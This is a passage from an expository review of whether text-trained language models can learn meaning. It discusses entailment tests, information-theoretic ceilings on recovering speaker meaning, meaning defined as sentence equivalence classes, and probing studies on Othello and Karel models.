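$$p(z \mid w) \propto \exp(\alpha\, I(z; w) - c(z)).$$

Here *I* is how much the text tells a listener about the world, *c* is its cost (for example, its length), and α is how much weight the speaker gives to information. A sentence that follows from what the speaker has already said tells the listener nothing new. With $ marking the end of a text, their main theorem is that

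$$x \text{ entails } y \iff \frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}.$$

The left side compares how often speakers who have said *x* go on to say *y* with how often they stop. If *x* entails *y*, then *y* adds no information, and this ratio depends only on the effort of saying *y*. The right side makes the same comparison for speakers who have just said *y*. Repeating *y* never adds information, so this ratio also depends only on that effort. The two sides are therefore equal if *y* adds no information after *x*.

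Suppose people who have said "John has a cat" are 1,000 times as likely to stop as to repeat it. If people who have said "John has two cats" are also 1,000 times as likely to stop as to add "John has a cat", the test indicates that "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat". If people who have said "John likes animals" are only 20 times as likely to stop as to add "John has a cat", the test doesn't indicate entailment.

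*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a correction to the theorem. The two sides can also be equal when *x* and *y* nearly contradict each other. In that case, most speakers who say *x* believe that *y* is false and never add it, but for the few who believe both, *y* is very informative and worth adding. These effects can cancel out when averaged over all speakers. So the test detects every entailment, but it sometimes also flags pairs that have no entailment.

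Using the test by counting sentences would take an enormous amount of text. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen assume that each extra word makes a sentence about 21 times rarer. For sentences of ℓ words, the number of training sentences that guarantees a good estimate is then about

$$n = \frac{128 \times 21^{\,\ell + 1}}{\delta \varepsilon^2},$$

where ε is the error they allow in the logarithm of the ratios and δ is roughly the chance of exceeding it. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, four-word sentences need about 10¹⁰ training sentences, which is close to the size of GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences need about 10¹⁷, or ten million times as much.

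The second figure may be far too low. The test depends on how often two sentences appear in a row, and the paper's appendix first accounts for both sentences but then leaves out the factor of two. Including it would raise the estimate for ten-word sentences to about 10³². However, these amounts are enough to guarantee accuracy, and less text might be enough in practice.

A language model doesn't have to count whole sentences, because it can generalise from similar ones. But the test depends on the probability of saying *y* twice in a row, which rarely happens in ordinary text. Merrill and colleagues therefore tried the test on artificial text, with three possible worlds and seven utterances. A simple model, which predicted each utterance from the previous two, separated entailments from other pairs better than raw counts did.

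They also prove a more general result that doesn't depend on Grice. Text probabilities determine a relation such as entailment if any two languages that differ in that relation would give some text different probabilities. This assumption is much weaker, but the proof gives no method for finding the relation and doesn't guarantee that a computer could find it.

### A test that worked backwards

In 2024 Merrill and colleagues tried the entailment test on real language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, using pairs of English sentences that people had labelled. They took logarithms to turn the equation into a score:

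$$\log p(xy) - \log p(x\$) - \log p(yy) + \log p(y\$).$$

In theory, the score should be about 0 for entailments and higher for other pairs. On four general collections of sentence pairs, the score separated the two groups better than chance, but entailments scored higher. Models that predicted text better generally showed this reversal more strongly. The predicted direction worked better for pairs that tested "and" and "or".

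This is probably because people write more redundantly than the theory assumes. Merrill and colleagues used two classifiers, then checked by hand, to find sentences that followed from the five sentences before them. The share ranged from 0.24% of sentences in Wikipedia to 1.88% in a collection of news articles, while the theory would predict at most about 0.001%. Some of these sentences repeat a point for emphasis, as when a reviewer complains that a beer came with a lemon in it and adds, "Not an orange- a lemon." Others sum up a review or state the conclusion of an argument.

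Merrill and colleagues first considered that speakers might repeat themselves in case listeners miss something. They adjusted the test to allow for this, but the test still worked only in reverse. They think a better explanation is that people often give reasons before a conclusion to make it easier to follow. This could explain the reversal, but it doesn't yet explain why "and" and "or" are different. They also acknowledge that the models may be estimating the probabilities badly.

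This is evidence that the models' probabilities reflect something about entailment, but the researchers did not extract entailment from text alone. Most of the results ran opposite to the theory's prediction, and the researchers found the right direction only by comparing the scores with human labels. The reversed score may also partly reflect how closely two sentences are related, since a sentence usually shares words and a topic with whatever it entails.

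### A ceiling on recovering what a speaker means

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, are concerned with speaker meaning. Let *M* be what the speaker intends, *U* the utterance and *C* the context, which includes everything except the current utterance. *H*(*M* | *U*) is the entropy of the meaning given the utterance, or how many bits of information about the meaning a listener who knows only the utterance lacks on average. The mutual information *I*(*M*; *C* | *U*) is, by definition, how much this falls when the listener also learns the context:

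$$I(M; C \mid U) = H(M \mid U) - H(M \mid U, C).$$

Rearranging gives

$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U).$$

The uncertainty an utterance leaves about what the speaker means has two parts, one that context resolves and one that nothing resolves. Suppose a guest who says "It's cold in here" is equally likely to want the window shut or the heating on. The words alone leave 1 bit of uncertainty. If the host can see that the window is already shut, the guest must want the heating on, so context resolves the whole bit.

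The ceiling comes from Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. Suppose there are *k* possible meanings, and a reader who guesses the meaning from the utterance is wrong with probability *e*. Correcting her guess takes two steps.

1. Tell her whether she is wrong. This takes *H*₂(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*) bits on average.
2. If she is wrong, tell her which of the other *k* − 1 meanings is right. This takes at most log₂(*k* − 1) bits, and she needs it only a fraction *e* of the time.

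Together, the corrections must supply everything that the utterance left open, so

$$H(M \mid U) \le H_2(e) + e \log_2(k - 1).$$

If there are ten equally likely meanings and the utterance leaves 1 bit open, then *H*₂(*e*) + 3.17*e* must be at least 1. The smallest possible error rate *e* is then about 0.135, so no reader can be right more than about 86% of the time. The real limit is often lower. For example, an utterance that leaves two equally likely meanings also leaves 1 bit open, but no reader can then be right more than 50% of the time.

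Cheng and Cotterell tested the ceiling using artificial languages with ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen symbols. Ten symbols had fixed meanings, and the meanings of the other five depended on context. Neural networks that saw only the symbols stayed below the ceiling, as the proof requires. In the language where speakers used fixed symbols 60% of the time, the ceiling was about 80%, but even the best possible guesser would be right only 64% of the time.

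Cheng and Cotterell then turned to Mandarin, whose speakers often leave out pronouns. A speaker can ask "Have chewing gum?" to mean "Do you have chewing gum?" The data were 904,996 television subtitles with one pronoun each, which the speaker had dropped in about a fifth of cases. They trained decoders to identify the pronoun, out of 12 possibilities, from the internal states of six models. A baseline that copied the pronoun if it was there and otherwise guessed "I" was right 85% of the time, and the models did little better. The paper gives the ceiling as 0.93 in one place and 0.94 in another.

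That figure appears to be based on only 13 forms (the 12 pronouns and a dropped pronoun), not on whole sentences. If so, it isn't an upper limit for the models, which were also given the rest of the sentence. For example, "Have chewing gum?" is a question, so the missing pronoun is more likely to be "you" than "I".

The last test used 38,975 rounds of a game in which a speaker described one of three colours, for example as "Darkish red", and the listener picked the right one. The models had to estimate the colour from the words alone. Cheng and Cotterell calculated a ceiling of 0.70 for estimates within 0.2 of the true colour, with colours measured on scales from 0 to 1. Every model stayed below that ceiling.

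Their proof for continuous meanings like colours has a gap, however. They choose reference points at least 0.4 apart and assume that any estimate within 0.2 of the true colour is closest to the same reference point as the true colour. Suppose two reference points on a line are at 0 and 0.4. A true value of 0.19 is closest to 0, but an estimate of 0.21, only 0.02 away, is closest to 0.4. So they have not proved that 0.70 is a limit. The proof for a finite list of meanings doesn't have this problem.

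Even that proof has less to do with learning than the paper's title suggests. It holds for any method of decoding, even if the reader knows the language perfectly. When Sita overhears that a bat is stuck in the window, she can't tell which kind of bat the speaker means, however good her English is. A Mandarin speaker who saw one subtitle with no picture would face the same limit as the models.

In the paper, context also includes the earlier conversation, which is often available as text. The decoders received one subtitle at a time, but a language model can process the whole scene if a user puts it in the prompt, and most sentences in its training data appeared alongside other sentences. It still lacks access to context that nobody wrote down, such as who is looking at whom. Cheng and Cotterell leave the effect of adding context to future work.

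### What the proofs mean for the two views

None of these theorems requires a learner to have intentions or includes an interpreter, so they can't be used to determine whether a model's states have meaning of their own. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a machine that recognised every entailment in English would still produce meaningless sentences.

But the theorems do count against the argument that a model can't learn anything about meaning because it is trained only on form. If people choose what to write partly because of what it means, the frequencies of their sentences carry information about which sentences follow from which. This also limits what words could mean in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's imaginary community, whose texts match English sign for sign. If its writers choose their sentences as the entailment theorem assumes, those sentences must have largely the same entailments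 as ours, though their words could still refer to different things.

The theorems support the learning view for relations among concepts, the part of meaning that Piantadosi and Hill care about most. They do not support the stronger claim that text alone determines reference, because someone could reassign what all the words refer to, as Putnam did, without changing which expressions have the same value or which sentences entail which others.

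The entailment test identifies even the relations only if the analyst using it knows how the writers choose their sentences. The analyst applies the test by comparing probabilities that a model assigns. The model could assign the right probabilities without using entailment in any other task, so finding out whether it uses entailment elsewhere requires experiments on the model itself.

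## Meaning defined as a class of interchangeable sentences

Merrill and colleagues asked whether a learner can tell when two expressions have the same value, even if it never learns what that value is. A more radical option is to drop the value and define meaning by sameness alone. The meaning of "It's raining" would then be the set of all sentences interchangeable with it, such as "Rain is falling". Frege made a similar move in geometry in 1884, when he proposed that the direction of a line is the class of lines parallel to it. But there is a test for whether lines are parallel, and this definition of meaning needs a test for whether sentences are interchangeable.

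### Classes that people assign

Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023), in *Taming AI Bots*, define meaning in this way and hold that the test has to come from outside the text. They start with a function φ that turns each complete sentence into a list of numbers, one for each of a fixed set of classes. A sentence belongs to the class with the highest number. Two sentences are equivalent if they belong to the same class, and the meaning of a sentence *x* is everything equivalent to it:

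$$[x] = \{\, x' : x' \sim_\varphi x \,\}.$$

Two sentences can therefore have the same meaning without sharing a word. How much they have in common depends on φ. One of the paper's main examples sorts sentences into toxic and harmless. If φ does only that, "The cat is asleep" and "Rome is in Italy" have the same meaning. A finer φ would separate them, but the definition doesn't specify how fine φ should be.

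The argument that φ must come from outside has four steps.

1. A sentence expresses something in a person's head, where nobody can run an experiment to find it.
2. So people can describe a meaning only with more sentences, and none of these is the standard version.
3. The sentences alone don't settle which of them belong together, so something else has to.
4. For text, that something is people's judgement, and people may disagree.

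Soatto and colleagues contrast this with a photograph of a chair. The photograph contains only pixels, but someone who doubts that there was a chair can try to sit on it. They think no such check exists for text. That seems too pessimistic, because if a guest says "It's cold in here" and the host shuts the window, the guest's reaction is some evidence of whether the host understood. The learning view also denies step 3.

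They conclude that a model trained only to predict text contains no meaning. In their terms, a sentence ends with a special end marker, and only complete sentences have meanings. Nothing comes after the end marker, so a model that only predicts the next token never has to sort complete sentences by meaning. Human feedback on complete sentences can add this sorting later.

This argument depends on the end marker. In ordinary text, a sentence usually ends with a full stop and another sentence follows, and developers normally put the end marker after a whole document. Keeping track of what the last sentence meant helps a model predict the next one.

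Soatto and colleagues tested their claim by showing models two examples, then asking which of two replies people had preferred. LLaMA-7B was trained only to predict text. Alpaca-7B is the same model after further training to follow instructions. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. The second column is the score for always giving the same answer, and the last is for a model specialised in predicting people's preferences.

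| Replies | Same answer | LLaMA-7B | Alpaca-7B | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More helpful | 50.3 | 61.1 | 59.0 | 71.4 |
| Less harmful | 51.7 | 51.6 | 52.8 | 72.0 |
| Answers from web research | 57.3 | 63.1 | 68.9 | 76.7 |
| Physics forum | 53.5 | 57.5 | 61.4 | 78.1 |
| Engineering forum | 53.0 | 55.4 | 56.4 | 68.4 |
| Simple explanations forum | 53.8 | 57.0 | 59.1 | 71.5 |

This is weak support. The LLaMA-7B scores appear under the heading "Pre-trained LLMs cannot capture meanings", but LLaMA-7B beat the constant answer by almost 11 points on helpfulness, where it also outscored Alpaca-7B. Two examples can hardly have taught it what makes a reply helpful. Alpaca-7B is also a poor test of what human judgement adds, because another language model wrote most of the examples used to train it further.

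A deeper problem is that preferences aren't meanings, since two readers can agree completely on what a reply means and still disagree about whether it is helpful. Votes on the forums were often split, with an average entropy between 0.77 and 0.85 bits (a 75–25 split gives 0.81). Soatto and colleagues accept that a meaning "rests on shaky grounds" if half the annotators call a sentence toxic and half don't. They suggest a sentence may need a probability for each class instead of a single class.

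Even so, they do what Lewis did, which is to grant that people assign meaning and then describe the assignments mathematically.

### Classes that the text supplies

A test for sameness can also come from the text, as strings of 0s and 1s illustrate. Suppose a string is permitted if it contains an even number of 1s. A learner finds out which strings are permitted but isn't told the rule. It counts two strings as equivalent if exactly the same continuations make them permitted.

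| Start | Add nothing | Add 0 | Add 1 | Add 10 | Add 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | permitted | permitted | no | no | permitted |
| 0110 | permitted | permitted | no | no | permitted |
| 1 | no | no | permitted | permitted | no |
| 0100 | no | no | permitted | permitted | no |

The rows for 00 and 0110 would match however many columns we added, because any continuation adds the same number of 1s to both. The same goes for 1 and 0100. So infinitely many strings fall into two classes. Strings in the same class are called Nerode equivalent, and the classes correspond to the states of the smallest machine that can recognise the permitted strings. To process a string of any length, the machine only has to store the class of the part it has read so far.

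The learner finds both classes without help, but the analyst supplies the word "even". The same two classes could have other interpretations. The strings might record a light switch, with 1 for a minute when someone pressed it and 0 for a minute when nobody did. If the lamp is off at the start, the permitted strings are those that leave it off at the end. Or each 1 might be a ferry crossing, and the permitted strings are those that end with the ferry back home.

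Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, apply the same idea to language models. Tian Yu Liu and Stefano Soatto worked on both this paper and *Taming AI Bots*, which had come out five months earlier. A language model rarely rules out a continuation completely, so the new definition uses scores. The meaning of a text *s* is the function that gives every possible continuation *t* = *a*₁…*a*ₘ the score

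$$M_s(t) = \left( \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(a_i \mid s\, a_1 \dots a_{i-1}) \right)^{1/m}.$$

A continuation's score is the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. For example, a continuation of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.02 scores √(0.5 × 0.02) = 0.1. Two texts have the same meaning for the model if every continuation scores the same after both.

Nobody can check every continuation. Liu and colleagues therefore have the model write 20 continuations of each text, at most 20 tokens long, and average how much the scores differ:

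$$d(u, v) \approx \frac{1}{40} \sum_{t} \left| \log M_u(t) - \log M_v(t) \right|.$$

If "Shall I make the tea?" scores 0.2 after "The kettle is boiling" and 0.1 after "The kettle has boiled", it adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the sum. A continuation that scores the same after both texts adds nothing.

### How well continuations match people's judgements

Liu and colleagues tested each method on seven collections of sentence pairs that people had already rated for similarity. They measured how closely the method's ranking of the pairs agreed with the ranking from people's ratings, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation.

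| Model and method | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Falcon-7B, next token only | 22.4 |
| Falcon-7B, probability of one sentence given the other | 47.5 |
| GPT-2, continuations | 49.3 |
| Falcon-7B, continuations | 65.7 |
| LLaMA-33B, continuations | 66.6 |
| SimCSE-BERT, trained to compare sentences | 76.3 |

Soatto and colleagues accepted that a model trained only to predict text could group sentences by their predicted continuations, but they didn't regard this as meaning. They were right that the next token alone reveals little about meaning, since "The" is likely after almost anything. Falcon-7B scores low using only the next token, but far higher using continuations of up to 20 tokens. None of the models scored by their continuations was trained on people's similarity ratings, although Liu and colleagues used one set of ratings to choose the distance formula and the number and length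 of the continuations.

They also tested entailment, which can run in only one direction, whereas the distance between two sentences is the same both ways. "Cody, the neighbor's dog, is barking" entails "A dog is barking", but not the other way round. A continuation like "Therefore, I can't sleep" suits both sentences. So the continuations of the entailed sentence should mostly suit the other one too, while some continuations about Cody should suit only the first. Liu and colleagues take the lower of the two scores for each continuation, which gives the overlap between the sentences, and check which sentence is closer to that overlap. On pairs where one sentence was known to entail the other, this method picked the right direction 63.6% of the time with LLaMA-13B, compared with 50% for guessing. Like the entailment theorem, the method relies on an assumption about what writers tend to say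 next.

For single words, the method compares how well each fits the text on both sides of it. "The dog is barking" stays true if "animal" replaces "dog". In "Any dog is an animal", "German Shepherd" can replace the first "dog", but a more general word might make the sentence false. The method works only if sentences like the first are more common, which Liu and colleagues expected. In a test on 166 pairs such as "dog" and "animal", the models did 12.7 to 18.1 percentage points better than chance at finding the more general word, and Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that their expectation was correct.

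The definition also applies to pictures, if a model can continue from them. Liu and colleagues used LLaVA, which accepts images, to measure how similar pairs of photographs were, and the agreement with people's ratings was 81.5. The best score for CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, was 72.1.

### What changed between the two definitions

Liu and colleagues drop the earlier definition because it offers no obvious way to combine meanings. Scores can be combined, for example by taking the higher of two scores for each continuation, which gives something like "or". This favors the new definition, but it doesn't address the earlier argument that training on text alone leaves a model without meaning.

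Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) present both definitions in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*. They write that models can represent meanings either as classes of complete sentences, after further training, or as classes of incomplete sentences with the same continuations, after training on text alone. They call the claim that models fundamentally can't represent meanings "incorrect once suitable definitions are established". They neither withdraw the 2023 statement that such a model contains no meaning nor explain how it fits with the new one.

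Both statements can be true if they use "meaning" in different senses. The first definition relies on people to sort the sentences, while the second sorts them by the model's own probabilities. But a person still has to decide how similar two sets of probabilities must be to count as the same. The 2024 formula requires them to be exactly equal, which is too strict because nearly every class would then contain only one text. In 2025 Giorgos Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a standard language model almost always gives different inputs different internal states, and they found no exceptions in billions of comparisons on six models.

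Allowing small differences creates another problem. "The train leaves at 6:00" is very close to "The train leaves at 6:01", which is very close to "The train leaves at 6:02", and so on until the train leaves at midnight. If close sentences had the same meaning, all of these would. Closeness therefore gives a map of meanings with distances between them, rather than sorting sentences into classes. Such a map may be more useful than classes, but it isn't how Soatto and colleagues first defined meaning.

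### Meaning as a pattern of extensions

Bradley, Terilla and Vlassopoulos had already proposed a related definition in *An enriched category theory of language* (2021). Category theory, a branch of mathematics, describes objects through the arrows between them. Here the objects are texts, and an arrow runs from *x* to *y* if *y* contains *x*. Each arrow is labelled with π(*y* | *x*), the probability that *x* extends to *y*. In their illustration, "red" extends to "red firetruck" with probability 0.02 and to "red idea" with probability 0.00001. The probability for "blue sky" is 0 because it doesn't contain "red".

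The numbers multiply along a path. If "red firetruck" extended to "the red firetruck was late" with probability 0.05, "red" would extend to the whole sentence with probability 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. The meaning of a text *x* is its complete pattern of probable extensions:

$$h^x(c) = \pi(c \mid x).$$

The idea comes from the Yoneda lemma, a basic theorem implying that an object's relations to all other objects determine it up to an exact structural match. These patterns can be combined in ways that single texts can't. For example, one can represent "he or she" by taking, for each extension, the higher of the probabilities given "he" and given "she", which produces a pattern that belongs to no existing word.

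Meaning defined this way also allows a kind of implication. In a simplified version without probabilities, "red" implies "blue" in the context of "French flag" if every text that contains "French flag" and "red" also contains "blue". "Red" does not imply "blue" in the context of "ruby". This kind of implication depends on which words occur together, not on what is true. Someone can write that the French flag is partly red without mentioning blue, even though the flag is also partly blue.

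Bradley and colleagues conclude that models which continue texts well have "necessarily learned some semantic information". This follows almost directly from their definition, since such a model has learned the probabilities, which they define as the meanings. This conclusion wouldn't persuade Bender and Koller, who define meaning as a relation to something outside the text. In 2025 Bradley and Juan Pablo Vigneaux developed the theory further and showed how to calculate the numbers on the arrows from a model's next-token probabilities.

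Under this definition, no two different texts have the same meaning, even if one paraphrases the other. Every text extends to itself with probability 1. If "It's raining" and "Rain is falling" had the same pattern, each would have to extend to the other with probability 1, so each would have to contain the other. In the version of the theory that turns probabilities into distances, the two sentences are infinitely far apart because neither contains the other. Liu and colleagues avoid this by comparing only what comes after each text.

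### Paraphrases and reference

Comparing continuations still separates some sentences that mean the same thing. "It's raining" and "Il pleut" are good translations of each other, but one is usually followed by English and the other by French. Continuations depend on the language, the tone and who is probably speaking, as well as on meaning.

Punctuation also affects which continuations are likely. "The dog ate the bone" can continue with "and" if it has no full stop, but after a full stop a capital letter is more likely. When Liu and colleagues left out the full stops they had added to incomplete sentences, Falcon-7B's average agreement with people fell from 65.7 to 60.1. The same problem arises with pictures and captions. LLaVA tends to describe a photograph but may continue a caption in almost any direction, so the method gives a photograph and an accurate caption for it different meanings.

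An analyst can reduce these differences by controlling the continuations. Liu and colleagues added "This sentence implies" after each sentence, and LLaMA-13B's average rose from 65.3 to 77.8, slightly above that of the model trained to compare sentences. The added words direct the continuations towards what follows from a sentence and away from its style. By choosing these words, the analyst decides which differences count as differences in meaning, a decision Soatto and colleagues had given to annotators.

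None of these definitions gets around Putnam's permutations, so none determines what words refer to. Annotators don't help as long as they only say which sentences belong together. They know that "cat" refers to cats, but they would sort the sentences the same way if it referred to cherries. As with the 0s and 1s, the classes can be right without determining what their members are about.

### Learners who watch and learners who act

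One way to find out whether the 0s and 1s record a lamp would be to press the switch. Some people think a learner must be able to act on the world like this to understand it. In 2024 Liu and colleagues used the term "naive realism" for the view that only models which actively interact with the physical world can arrive at the one true model of it. They rejected this view, arguing that any model inferred from a finite set of measurements is an abstract construct, whether the learner gathered them actively or passively.

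Soatto and colleagues don't name anyone who holds that all active learners end up with one true model. They call these learners "Gibsonian Observers", after the psychologist James Gibson, but the only work they cite for the term is a 2009 paper on vision by Soatto himself. Gibson held that animals perceive by moving around and sampling what there is to see. The philosopher Alva Noë argued in *Action in Perception* (2004) that perceiving depends on practical knowledge of how movement changes what we sense. Neither view requires all active learners to end up with the same model. Soatto and colleagues come close to these milder views in a footnote to their 2023 paper, where they say that the act of sitting gives the word "chair" its meaning.

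The best-known evidence for the milder view is a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein. They raised pairs of kittens in the dark except for sessions in a striped drum, where one kitten walked and its movements carried the other around in a basket. Both saw much the same things, but only the walkers learned to guide their paws by sight and avoid a steep drop. This is good evidence that kittens need to act in order to learn to see, but it doesn't show that every learner needs to act. Astronomers have learned a great deal about stars by observing them, without being able to move them.

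Acting helps to separate causes from coincidences. Someone watching a room may see that the lamp is off whenever the curtains are open, and can close the curtains to find out whether they matter. Readers can learn the result from a text, as they can with the Higgs boson, but they depend on what other people chose to test and write down.

Computer scientists have shown that choosing the questions can make it much easier to learn the rules behind strings like the 0s and 1s. E. Mark Gold showed in 1978 that finding the smallest machine that fits a given list of permitted and forbidden strings is, in general, as hard as many problems for which nobody knows a fast method. In 1987 Dana Angluin showed that a learner can find the machine efficiently if it may ask whether any string it chooses is permitted and have its guesses corrected. These questions are still about strings, so the learner could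 not determine from the answers whether the strings recorded a lamp or a ferry.

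## What experiments find inside trained models

A learner that sees only permitted strings of 0s and 1s can't tell whether they record a lamp or a ferry, but it can track which of two states the object is in. Researchers can check whether a language model does something similar, because they can read every number inside it as it runs. But the numbers are unlabeled, so an analyst who says that some of them represent a game board or a bridge has to show that the representation is in the model and didn't come from her analysis.

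### How a probe works

At each layer, a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers *x*, often thousands of numbers long. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether *x* contains the fact that a certain square of a game board is empty. She collects many such lists, labels each with the right answer, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict the answer from the list. The simplest type is a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Each possible answer *k* has its own weights and gets the score

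$$w_k \cdot x = w_{k1}x_1 + w_{k2}x_2 + \dots + w_{kn}x_n.$$

The probe picks the answer with the highest score, and the analyst tests it on lists it hasn't seen before.

High accuracy on this test can be misleading. If a model's internal state were just a copy of the moves in a game so far, a powerful enough probe could learn the rules of the game from the analyst's labels and work out the board itself, because the moves determine the board. It would be as accurate as a probe on a model that had already worked out the board.

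Analysts have several ways to guard against this. They can use a linear probe, which can't do much computation, or train the same probe on an untrained network for comparison. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks. An analyst studying parts of speech assigns each word a random part of speech, so that "table" might be labelled a verb wherever it occurs, and trains a second probe to predict these labels. The model can't have learned them, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. If a probe got 97% of the real parts of speech right and 95% of the random ones, the 97% would be poor evidence that the model represents parts of speech.

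Even a fair probe shows only that the information is present in the model's internal state. Pollen on a squirrel's fur carries information about where the squirrel slept, but the squirrel doesn't use it. To test whether a model uses what the probe detects, the analyst changes the internal state so that the probe's reading changes, then lets the model continue and checks whether its output changes to match.

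### A board learned from lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tried this with the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Li and colleagues wrote each game as a list of the squares played, such as "F4", and trained a small language model on 20 million games of random legal moves to predict the next move. They didn't give the model the rules or the board, and nothing in its input showed that C4 is next to C5.

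After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It had not simply memorised games, since another model, trained without the quarter of all possible games that open with C5, made illegal predictions just 0.02% of the time.

The researchers then trained probes to identify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than their error rate of about 27% on an untrained network. Non-linear probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. This gap is good evidence that training had put some information about the board into the model.

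Their intervention gives stronger evidence. They altered the model's internal state until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then compared the moves the model predicted with the legal moves on the altered board. The alteration reduced the average number of mismatches per position from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, which the model could not have encountered in training.

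Li and colleagues concluded that the model encodes the board in a complicated, non-linear way. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler, linear encoding by labelling discs by owner instead of colour. The model predicts moves for both players in turn, and both follow the same rule, so the owner of a disc is more useful to know than its colour. A linear probe was right 99.6% of the time at its best layer with the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", but never more than 75% of the time with "black", "white" and "empty".

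Getting from one set of labels to the other requires knowing whose turn it is.

| Player to move | Owner of the disc | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | black |
| Black | yours | white |
| White | mine | white |
| White | yours | black |

No weighted sum of the first two columns gives the right colour in all four rows, but a non-linear probe can combine them. So the first team's probe did a small part of the computation itself. The analyst's choice of labels also mattered, since the wrong labels made a simple pattern look complicated, but she couldn't make arbitrary labels fit the model.

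Nanda and colleagues could also change the board with a single addition. They replaced *x* with *x* + α*d*, where *d* is the direction that the probe associates with "mine" and α is a number. Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 mismatches per position, and erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with about 2.7 with no change to *x*.

Nanda and colleagues also found that the model's internal representation of the board doesn't explain everything the model does. From about the middle of a game, the model often gets all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it gets the whole board right. They suggest that it uses shortcuts, because most empty squares are legal moves towards the end of a game. It still uses the board representation to some extent, since changing that representation late in a game also changed the predicted moves.

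In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven types of language model, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the random games, each type predicted an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models predicted two moves in a row, between 2.8% and 6.2% of the predictions were wrong. Earlier training on ordinary language often made a model worse at Othello.

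### Testing whether the probe supplied the meaning

Othello moves change the board but do not describe it. Programs come closer to having a meaning, because programmers define exactly what each command does. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a model on 500,000 short programs for Karel, a robot that moves around a grid and picks up or puts down markers. Before each program, the training text showed five starting grids and the five grids the program produced from them, but none of the states in between. By the end of training, the model could write a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

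Jin and Rinard then probed the model while it was writing programs. They used the probes to predict which way the robot would face after the commands written so far, where it would be relative to its starting point, and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. The probes' accuracy and the share of correct programs rose together during the second half of training.

The probe itself could still be producing this result. If the model stored only the starting grid and the commands it had written, a probe could learn from the analyst's labels what each command does and compute the robot's path itself. Jin and Rinard tested this explanation by changing what the commands mean.

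1. They kept the programs and the model's internal states exactly as they were.
2. They gave the commands new meanings. In one version, they only swapped "turn left" and "turn right". In another, all five commands changed, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward, for example.
3. They ran the programs again under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict the new paths from the old internal states.

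If the internal states only recorded commands, a probe should learn both sets of meanings equally well. The table shows the probe's percentage accuracy for the robot's current situation, averaged over the three properties.

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| Small neural network | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Larger neural network | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

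Every probe did best with the original meanings, so the model's states seem to fit them best, but it is harder to determine by how much. When all the meanings changed, four of the five commands turned the robot, up from two, which may have made its direction harder to track regardless of what the model had stored. Swapping left and right avoids this problem, but a probe can find the swapped path by reflecting the real one, so it should do fairly well even if the model tracks the real path. The larger probe also lost less accuracy than the linear one under both sets of changed meanings, which illustrates how much a strong probe can compute on its own.

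Jin and Rinard also think the model represents what it is about to write, but their evidence is thin. The larger probe predicted the robot's situation two commands ahead correctly 77.3% of the time, while guessing that the situation would not change would have been right 75.6% of the time. For one command ahead, that guess was more accurate than the probe.

These results bear on Bender and Koller's claim that a model could learn what programs do from unit tests only if its developer had equipped it to interpret them. Karel's grids are much like unit tests, and Jin and Rinard didn't equip their model to interpret them. But in this experiment the grids are also text, and the model learned how one part of a text depends on another without having to connect either part to a robot.

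### Ordinary, impossible and nonsensical events

Most text has no board or grid that an analyst could check for the right answer, but researchers can still test whether a model distinguishes possible events from impossible ones. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied four categories of events in *Is This Just Fantasy?*. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with yesterday inconceivable, because yesterday isn't the kind of thing that could chill anything.

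They developed their method on sentences from *Shades of Zero* (2025), an earlier study by Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman. The study found that people can tell impossible events from inconceivable ones, although they rate both as having almost no chance of happening. So people must be using something other than likelihood to tell them apart.

Earlier studies had tested language models by comparing the probabilities they gave to sentences, with unreliable results. That is unsurprising, since the probability of a sentence also depends on how common its words are and which words tend to go together. Lepori and colleagues looked inside the models instead. For each of *n* pairs of sentences that differ in category, they took the model's internal states at the final full stop, *x*⁺ and *x*⁻, and averaged the differences:

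$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(x_i^{+} - x_i^{-}\right).$$

The method classifies a new pair by checking which sentence's state lies further in the direction *v*. It can learn little of the task by itself, because it only takes an average.

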